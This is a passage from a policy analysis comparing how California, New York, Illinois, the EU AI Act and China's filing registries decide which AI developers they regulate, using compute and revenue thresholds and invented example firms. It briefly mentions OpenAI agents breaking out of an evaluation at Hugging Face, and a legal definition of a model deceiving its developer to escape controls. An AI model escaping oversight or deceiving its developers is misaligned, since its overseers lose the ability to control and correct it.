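| Models made by distillation | No clause | Clause removed in 2026 | No clause |
| Filing to enter a state list | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, from January 2027 |
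| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. Few companies with a national product could avoid all three, and Davis Wright Tremaine therefore describes the laws as a de facto national standard. But the New York and Illinois laws add very few developers to those California already covers, because all three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds. A developer that falls outside California's definitions will normally fall outside the others too, so comparing the states' lists would not reveal developers missing from all three.

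### Four developers under the three laws

The differences are easiest to see with four invented developers, all of which have customers in all three states.

| Developer | Compute it has used | Revenue last year | Position in all three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 5 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Well-funded start-up | 3 × 10²⁶ | None | Frontier developer |
| Foreign open-weight lab | 5 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | Outside the law |
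| Fine-tuner of a 2 × 10²⁶ model | 2 × 10²⁴ | $3 million | Outside the law, on the likelier reading |

The established lab is subject to every duty in these laws. It must publish its framework, send summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, file its statements in New York and Illinois and, from 2028, pay an auditor. Most of what state officials learn about frontier AI will come from companies like this one.

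The start-up may have an equally capable model and billions of dollars from investors, but no sales yet. It must report critical incidents and publish a page of basic facts when it releases a model. If it keeps the model for its own research, it does not have to publish anything or send the state a summary of the risks.

The foreign lab has plenty of revenue, but revenue matters only for developers that have already passed the compute threshold. People in California can download its model without the lab having to file any documents with the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that SB 53 would not have covered DeepSeek's latest models, although federal testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab later crossed the 10²⁶ threshold, New York's law would apply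 to any of its frontier models operating even partly in the state, but collecting a fine from a company with no American office could be difficult.

The fine-tuner presents a different problem because its model exceeds the compute threshold. The firm may have removed the safeguards from one of the most capable models in the world, yet no state would expect it to report.

All three states must set up a channel for the public to report critical incidents, but officials are required to review only those reports that come from frontier developers and "may review" the others. An incident also counts as critical only if it involves a frontier model, so a report about the foreign lab's model would not fit the definition. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models, but neither state encourages companies that have only smaller models to do the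 same.

### How last year's revenue delays the heavier duties

The revenue test looks at the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company acquires its heavier duties late. Take a start-up that has trained a frontier model and begins selling it in January 2027. It earns $20 million in the first month, and its monthly revenue then grows by 25% each month. Total revenue after n months, in millions of dollars, is:

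20 × (1.25ⁿ − 1) / 0.25 = 80 × (1.25ⁿ − 1)

In May 2027 the developer earns about $49 million, a rate of more than $500 million a year. Its total for the year reaches $516 million by the end of September. It earns $233 million in December alone and finishes the year with about $1.08 billion. It remains an ordinary frontier developer throughout 2027 because it had no revenue in 2026. It becomes a large one on 1 January 2028, about eight months after its monthly sales first reached an annual rate above $500 million. In Illinois, it does not have to hire an auditor until 90 days later, on 31 March.

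During those months the company may release several models and gain many millions of users. It must report critical incidents from the beginning, so officials have some information, but they have no framework against which to judge its conduct. The wait for the new status is a matter of weeks if a company passes $500 million in December, but more than ten months if it does so in February. Most established labs passed that threshold long ago, so the delay affects almost only new entrants.

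### What the states have learned so far

The clearest public result of SB 53 is a set of documents from companies that were already well known. Anthropic, for example, published its compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. California's legislators had found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Under the law, a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework.

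Far less is public about incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services must produce its first summary of them by 1 January 2027. The summary will be anonymised and combine the reports, so readers may not be able to tell how many developers filed them.

A low count would also be hard to interpret. Most kinds of critical incident require death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind involves a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify. A low count could mean that the models were safe, that near misses fell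 outside the definition, or that incidents occurred at developers with no duty to report.

### Burden, cliff edges and the yearly review

Opponents of state AI laws think the laws require too much even of this narrow group of developers. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that proposals in California and New York would impose costs far beyond those states' borders and require complicated paperwork. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog adds that a lab cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state, since each training run may cost a billion dollars.

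These three laws mainly require developers to produce nearly the same documents, so the second objection is less serious than it would be if the states demanded different models. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The lower tier is also easy to comply with, because a developer can put the required facts in the model card, the descriptive document that labs commonly publish with a new model. The burden of compliance is a good reason not to demand yearly audits from every three-person fine-tuning firm, but a start-up with billions of dollars should still have to write a safety plan.

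A fixed threshold can also treat very similar companies differently. One company with revenue of $499 million and another with $501 million may have trained equally capable models, yet only the second needs a framework and can be fined. The revenue threshold probably has little effect on how much companies sell, since few would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety plan, and the affiliate rule stops them from splitting the business in two. The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A lab can stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and use further computing to run the model instead, without having to tell anyone outside the company how close it came.

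The usual reply to such complaints is that officials will update the definitions. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that coverage. Considering the second question could improve the definitions, because outsiders can now learn little about a developer's compute.

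But the department can only recommend changes. Suppose a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations proves dangerous in February 2027, just after the first report. The next report is due by January 2028. A bill passed that year would usually take effect in January 2029, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to bring it in sooner (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Without that vote, nearly two years would pass between the discovery and the new definition. Legislators could act without waiting for the report, but then the yearly review would not have solved the problem.

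The review is also narrow, because the department must keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the leading labs use more compute, this may lead it to recommend a higher compute threshold, even if models below the current one are becoming more dangerous. The department could follow its instructions and never recommend covering a cheap model that matches last year's frontier models in ability.

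In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. In his latest proposal, on 18 November, Newsom called for emergency power to shut down AI systems, baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*. Each of these would give the state more control over the developers it covers, but none would by itself extend coverage to another developer.

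New York's first report recommending changes is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If California lowers its compute threshold before then, developers will lose the single national standard that made three state laws tolerable to many of them. The threshold may stay at 10²⁶ until the end of the decade if California waits for the other two states.

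## The European Union's AI Act: a wide lower tier and a rule for fine-tuners

The European Union's AI Act covers far smaller models than the American laws do, and a developer's duties under it don't depend on revenue. The Act regulates many uses of AI, but its rules for model developers concern general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

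### The two tiers

The Act does not say how much computing makes a model general-purpose, so the European Commission set a threshold in its guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is roughly the computing needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data, and it is a thousandth of California's threshold.

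The 10²³ figure is only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or simulates the weather is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it. Evo 2, the genome model trained with about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, would probably fall outside the rules too, since it generates genetic sequences. But a model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations is covered if it is good at a wide range of tasks.

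The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could spread widely and do serious harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs here if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the duties of what the Act calls the provider, usually the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name:

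| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Free and open-source model below the upper tier | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for officials | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
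| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Test the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | No | No | Yes |

The lower tier covers many developers, but officials learn little about them. A provider below 10²⁵ does not have to register. It keeps its technical documentation ready in case the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, requests it, but the office can only request documents for models it knows about. A small firm that has never worked out its training compute could go years without filing. But every provider must publish a summary of its training content, and outsiders can check whether it has. A researcher could count how many models in a random sample above 10²³ have a summary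 to estimate roughly how many providers ignore the Act.

The open-source exemption excludes some models that many people would call open. To qualify, anyone must be free to obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model without paying, and the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A licence for research only does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies with very many users to get separate permission. Providers that release models under such licences have the full set of lower-tier duties.

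One reason for the exemption is that a developer who publishes all this has already been transparent. That is a good argument for dropping some of the paperwork, since anyone can examine the model. It is a weaker one for exempting foreign developers from appointing a representative, because publishing the weights doesn't give officials a contact when something goes wrong.

A foreign developer can also shift its duties to a much smaller company. Normally, if a European firm builds a foreign model into a chatbot and sells it in the EU, the foreign developer is the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU, the European firm becomes the provider. A three-person start-up could become responsible for a model it didn't train and whose training data it has never seen.

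### Notification, and designation below the threshold

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model's training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate the total before the main training run begins. The Commission, unlike California, should therefore hear of many models long before release.

The estimate may be wrong by up to 30%. A provider could honestly calculate 8 × 10²⁴ for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10²⁵, and so not notify the Commission. A provider that does notify can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and belongs in the lower tier, but it cannot avoid the upper tier by promising good safeguards. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can place the model in the upper tier and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the date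 the model first qualified.

Of the four invented developers in the previous section, the established lab, the well-funded start-up with no revenue and the foreign open-weight lab would have the heaviest duties in the EU if they offered their models there. The open-weight lab, which no American state covers, used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would be in the upper tier and lose the open-source exemption. The fine-tuner would still be outside the upper tier.

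The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP for the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It weighs several criteria, including the model's size, test results and number of business users. Designation is the Act's main way to cover powerful models trained with little compute, such as those made by distillation. The developer has the upper-tier duties only once the Commission informs it of the decision, which may be long after the model's release.

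To be designated, a model must also match the most advanced models in ability or impact, and the Commission does not treat that level as fixed. As with the August framework in the United States, a cheap model that only matches last year's best may therefore not qualify on ability. A weaker model with millions of users could still qualify on impact.

In February 2026 the Commission postponed work on secondary rules about the criteria for designation, according to an internal document described by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The Commission can still use the criteria in the Act, but developers below the threshold have less idea of when to expect a designation.

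### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The guidelines call someone who alters another developer's general-purpose model a downstream modifier. A modifier becomes the provider of the altered model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities, or systemic risk. As a practical test, the European Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

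Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The usual formula gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose a firm fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, about as much text as 800 novels:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is 1/50,000 of the threshold. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used, the firm would spend about $30 on compute, but would need to spend about $1.5 million to become a provider. Even a modification that used 1% of the original compute, which they found typical, would need about 33 times as much to reach the threshold.

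The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. The firm becomes a provider only if it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or more than 5 trillion here. Few firms have that much text to add. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test now and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

Sometimes the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it. Fixed values then replace the one-third calculation:

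| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| General-purpose, with systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

These fallback values can be much stricter. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had kept its training data secret, the threshold would drop from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², and the firm would reach it with about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A modifier may therefore have more duties only because the original developer disclosed less.

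The Commission set the threshold so high for two main reasons. It wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without regulatory work, and it compares the altered model to a physical product, which EU law treats as new only after important changes. It chose a proportion rather than a fixed amount because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. With a fixed threshold, people who alter large models would become providers sooner than those who make the same change to small ones.

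An earlier draft would have covered more fine-tuners. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that in April 2025 the AI Office proposed that anyone who used more than a third of 10²² operations to modify a general-purpose model should become its provider. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens would reach that threshold. A specialist firm might have that much text, though the fine-tuner with 800 novels would still have been exempt. The draft already had a much higher threshold for systemic risk, and the office assumed that no modification at the time changed that risk significantly.

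That assumption is open to doubt because the amount of compute in a modification is a poor measure of its effect. A few thousand well-chosen examples can remove a model's safeguards or make it much better at one dangerous task. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that when a modification stays below the one-third threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who must update the model's documentation, although new training data can bring new biases and risks. The original provider seems to remain responsible by default, but the Act does not require modifiers to tell the provider what they have done.

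Orrick suggests that providers write such a duty into their contracts, along with rights to audit the modifier. That could work when a bank fine-tunes a closed model under a commercial agreement. It is much less practical for open weights, because the original developer may not know who has downloaded them and could lose its open-source exemption if the licence has too many conditions.

The one-third rule avoids one of the loopholes in California's law. In the earlier example, one company trained a base model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and another added 4 × 10²⁵, so neither was a frontier developer under California's law. In the EU, the first company would be in the upper tier, and the second would be too, because it added 57% of the original compute, which is more than one-third.

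A company can still take a model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations without becoming a provider under the one-third test. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total exceeds the threshold, but the addition is only 22% of the original, so the second company is not a provider. The April draft would have covered that company because that version also counted the combined total.

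The proportional test also becomes more lenient as the original model gets larger. Someone who starts from an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations can add up to 6.7 × 10²⁵ before passing a third of the original compute, which is more than six times what it takes to put a new model in the upper tier. So a company could do this much further training on one of the world's strongest models and, on this test, have no duties as its provider.

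The Commission could in principle decide that a $30 modification had created a new systemic risk, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly. But it would first have to learn of the modification, and nobody has to report one below the threshold.

### How many models the tiers cover, and who has signed the code

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and 22 more that might have. The newest entries in its list date from mid-2025, so the number is certainly higher now. The 33 models come from twelve developers, including well-known American labs, Mistral in France, Aramco in Saudi Arabia and three Chinese companies (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI). Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions separately.

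Even this list depends partly on guesswork. When a developer doesn't disclose its compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from test results, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put the model above the threshold. Epoch AI also searched mainly among developers with a lot of hardware, high scorers on public tests and popular downloads, so it would probably miss an obscure developer.

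The lower tier is harder to count. The Institute for Law & AI's figure of more than 200 models above 10²³, cited earlier, is an old minimum, and it includes models that are not general-purpose or that nobody offers in the EU. The lower tier includes every general-purpose model above 10²⁵, but the number of small providers between the two thresholds is much less certain.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The list does not include Meta or any Chinese developer.

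Only five of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list have signed at least the safety chapter, but those five made 23 of the 33 models listed. The other signatories include small European companies such as Pleias, which has no model on the list. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must explain to the AI Office how it complies by other means and can expect more requests for information.

It is not publicly known whether any Chinese developer has notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model. Developers have to notify the Commission only about models they offer in the EU, and some of the Chinese models on Epoch AI's list may not be offered there. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would help to settle the question, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The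 European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page gives providers an email address for notifications but does not name any models.

The missing list matters more for unfamiliar developers than for OpenAI or Google, whose models most people assume are covered. If the Commission published it, researchers could compare it with Epoch AI's list and ask about each model that appeared on only one.

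### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

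The office has few staff for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 when enforcement began, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for strong enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

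That is probably the best use of a small staff's time, but it also means that a law with a very wide lower tier may in practice work much like the short American lists. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Officials can hold these only with developers they know about.

The office depends largely on tips to find the others. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on somebody else's model. The second could be especially useful because those companies are entitled to documentation from most providers and will notice if they don't receive it. But they have no such right when the model is open-source and in the lower tier. The scientific panel could also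 send alerts, but its 60 experts first met only shortly before enforcement began.

Providers also have until August 2027 to make a model comply if they put it on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This later deadline applies to almost every released model on Epoch AI's list. The guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so an established developer that keeps improving an old model may keep the extra time. A new entrant's first model has no grace period, although the Commission has promised to give particular consideration to companies offering a systemic-risk model for the first time. A new entrant may therefore have to comply before its established rivals, the reverse of the delay in California.

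The break-in at Hugging Face exposed another limit of the Act. The OpenAI agents were taking part in an evaluation, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act applied, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission has some room to argue that it did, because under its guidelines a systemic-risk model's lifecycle starts at the main training run and providers should manage the model's risks from then on. That argument is harder to make for a model that a company never intends to release in the EU.

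### Whether to raise the upper threshold

The Commission now says the 10²⁵ threshold is under review. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more models were expected to pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will pass it by the end of 2028. Even with all the proposed posts, the two enforcement teams would have only about 110 people to cover those models and the entire lower tier.

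Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission, recommended raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ operations. This would make the upper tier much more manageable, but it would also remove most of the models that the EU covers there and California does not. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of these, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above 10²⁶. All four Chinese models would drop to the lower tier, as would Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model that Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers of the models that dropped could then regain the open-source exemption if their licences qualified.

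Many of the exempted models would be old and outclassed, so exempting them might do little harm. New models trained efficiently with perhaps 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be harder cases, because they could be far more capable than a 2024 model trained with the same compute. The Commission could designate those models one by one, but their developers would no longer have to notify it that the models exist.

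## China's filing system: a registry that does not depend on developer size

China's rules have no threshold for compute, revenue or number of staff. A three-person firm and a company with hundreds of millions of users both have to file if they offer certain AI services to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, keeps one list of algorithms and another of generative AI services.

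### The rules behind the two lists

The algorithm list came first. Since March 2022, companies have had to file recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app, if the service has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilisation". In January 2023 a second set of rules extended this duty to AI-generated images, video and voices. The duty applies to firms that serve the public and to those that supply them with the technology. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for the version it sells to businesses, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers.

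The second list grew out of the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023). The Measures repeat the earlier wording on who must file, but officials soon began to demand a separate, much more thorough filing for generative services. Lawyers call the result "dual filing". A company files its algorithm with the central regulator and its generative service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

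No rule defines "public opinion properties". *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the filing duty covers every AI service open to the public, including services developed abroad. A fine-tuner that no American state requires to report would have to file in China as soon as it offered its model to the Chinese public, while a start-up that had spent billions on a model and used it only for its own research would not.

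### What a firm submits and what officials test

A firm files its algorithm online, with its business licence, the identity documents of its legal representative and of the person responsible for the algorithm, and a signed promise to comply. It describes the algorithm's data sources and design, and the product that uses it, including the number of monthly users. It also assesses its own risks on a template that varies by type of algorithm. The template for recommendation systems focuses on bias and manipulation, and the one for generative systems on national security, misinformation and harmful output. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise considered this filing largely a formality. The 2022 rules even let a firm complete it up to ten working days after launch.

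The generative AI filing takes place before launch and has five main attachments:

- a report on the firm's own security assessment
- the agreement that users accept
- the rules its staff follow when labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The firm also gives the provincial office accounts to test the model. If officials dislike the answers, the firm adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The lawyers, whom Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024, disagreed about who does the testing. Some believed that provincial offices ran their own tests, others believed that these offices only forwarded documents to Beijing, and some said that the CAC used outside agencies. All expected the tests to focus on whether the content was politically and legally acceptable.

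Scholars disagree about whether the filing requirement amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, reported that many firms now only register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that officials made filing work like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The accounts of repeated testing support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. Pi and colleagues also note that launching without a filing number is illegal.

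Very little of this material becomes public. The CAC publishes the company's name, the product, its purpose and its filing number, but not the test results. For years it released these details in batches of Word documents. In November 2026 it opened a single filing website, where the public can search by company, filing name or number, according to IT Home's *Filing system for new internet technologies and applications goes online* (2026).

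### A lighter route for apps built on a filed model

A firm whose app only calls a model that someone else has filed can register with its local office instead. Pi and colleagues describe this registration as mainly record-keeping, without substantive approval in advance. The app must then display the name of the model it uses and a filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on its product page.

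Eligibility for the lighter route appears to depend on whether the firm has changed the model. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 filings, counts a company that fine-tunes an open-source model as a developer and one that installs it unaltered as a deployer. The firm in the EU example that spent about $30 on fine-tuning was far below the European threshold. In China, it would probably need the full filing, with a keyword list and official tests, if it put the altered model in a public chatbot.

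Registration gives officials a record of which apps depend on which models. If they find a serious flaw in a filed model, they can look for the registered apps that list it and contact the firms behind them. None of the American or European schemes described so far produces such a record. The Interim Measures also give app builders a reason to name their supplier, because they require models to come from a lawful source. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* suggests that a model's presence in the filing records (2024) could serve as evidence of this. However, the record depends on builders naming their models accurately, and a firm can switch to another model after it registers.

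### More than a thousand filed services

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and local offices had registered another 955 apps, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Cui (2025) in China Daily, Digital Policy Alert, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and TMTPost's *988 generative AI services filed by 30 June* (2026).

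| End of | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not reported |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Officials now add more registered apps, which firms build on other companies' models, than filed services. In 2025 they added 446 filed services and 330 registered apps. In the first ten months of 2026 they added 497 filed services and 520 registered apps.

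The algorithm list is much longer. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. Judging by their categories, most of these entries are algorithm filings. The five organisations with the most entries had 105 between them, less than 2% of the total. About 76% of the organisations had filed only one algorithm, so Pi and colleagues conclude that most organisations on the list are small.

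That conclusion is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Tencent leads their count with 33 entries, whereas Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counts 66 for Alibaba, presumably because it includes filings by Alibaba's subsidiaries. Some of the organisations with a single filing could therefore belong to very large groups. Others may be large organisations that do little AI work. Qian found public hospitals, state-controlled banks and Tesla in the filing data.

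Even so, the list has thousands of names that would never appear on a short list of leading labs. It can also include developers before they become famous. DeepSeek was in a batch published seven months before its breakthrough in January 2025.

### Models and services outside the lists

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A lab can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without filing. Military research and services aimed only at foreign customers don't require filing either. If agents escaped from a Chinese company's internal evaluation, as OpenAI's did, the model involved might not be on either list.

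Open weights probably fall outside the rules too if the developer only posts them for download. The Measures apply to services that provide generated text, images or other content, and posting a file of parameters is not obviously such a service. Anyone who runs the model as a public chatbot in China has to file, but someone who downloads it for private use or runs it in another country does not.

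Officials may also lose track of models already on the list. Qian found that one entry normally covers a whole family, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single "DeepSeek". Providers must report changes to their filing within ten working days, but the CAC announced only one changed filing for September and October 2026, when it listed more than 1,100 services. Chinese labs release new versions far more often than that. Britain's register of government algorithms has also gone out of date. Pi and colleagues found that, in 2025, a 2022 entry for a police tool still listed an impact assessment as forthcoming, although the police had put the tool on hold.

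Nobody has published a good estimate of how many firms should file but don't. A report summarised by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) counted more than 1,500 large models released in China by the end of 2025, about twice the number of filed services. But one service may use several models, and many models never become public services. An earlier count by the news site 36Kr, which Bit Wise cites, found 305 models in May 2024, about 45% of which had been filed. Research institutions had made 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

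The gap may be larger, judging by company registrations. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in those six months. Over the same period, the CAC and its local offices added 240 filed services and 163 registered apps. Most of the new companies may have no public AI product, and some will file later. But if one in a hundred had launched a public product, that would be 550 services, more than were added to the two lists combined.

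### How officials deal with unfiled services

A company that fails to file may be unable to launch, or may have to take its service down and pay a fine. In extreme cases, the people responsible can face criminal charges. App stores do part of the enforcement. Pi and colleagues report that some stores have removed apps that broke the rules and now require an algorithm filing number before they list a new one. This requirement can catch a small firm that the regulator has never heard of, but a firm that offers its chatbot only on its own website avoids this check.

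Some firms may not realise that the rules apply to them. In *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?*, Zhu and Lü (2026) warn that businesses adding a supplier's model to customer service, teaching or office software often give too little thought to whether they can launch straight away. Enforcement in AI became considerably stricter in late 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. The CAC's latest announcement gives the number of services that filed, but not the number of unfiled services that officials found. Researchers could now estimate the rate of non-filing by looking up a random sample of public AI apps and websites on the new search page.

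### What officials learn about dangerous abilities

A registry that covers many developers is of limited use if its filings contain little about the main risks. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes China's registry as designed mainly to manage the effect of AI on public opinion. A model could pass every test on forbidden topics and still be very good at breaking into computers. The submissions that Pi and colleagues list include the model's architecture but not its training compute or any tests of whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *AI Model Registries* also finds that existing registries give governments too little information about the abilities, computing and security of the most advanced models.

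A Chinese national standard that took effect in 2025 asks firms for more, including audits of training data and monitoring of the model's output after launch. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

The best argument for the wide list is that officials can add questions later. They already have the companies' contact details and the legal power to demand documents. The CAC has extended the system from recommendation algorithms to chatbots and, more recently, to AI that runs on phones. In July 2026 it announced seven such services, including Apple Intelligence (Xinhua, *Seven on-phone generative AI services complete filing*, 2026). Officials could add a question about hacking ability to the same forms.

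Testing the answers would be much harder. In 2024, when fewer than 200 services had completed the full filing, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough checks for high-risk models only. In September and October 2026, the CAC accepted 133 more, or about two a day. An evaluation of dangerous abilities can take specialists weeks, so the CAC could not give one to every applicant without far more staff. It could use the filings to choose a few dozen services for closer study, including some from unknown firms, but a list of product names and keywords would be a poor basis for that choice.

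### Delay, subsidies and control of speech

For a small firm, the main burden is probably the wait. Qian puts it at two to five months for a developer's own model and two to three for an app that uses an existing one. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average to two months and offered one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A large company can keep paying its staff while it waits, but a start-up may run out of money. The public lists contain only successful filings, so they don't show how many firms gave up.

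The burden may also push some developers out of regulators' sight. Bit Wise suggests that companies might shift to serving business customers, which carries lighter requirements, or launch abroad first while they wait for approval at home.

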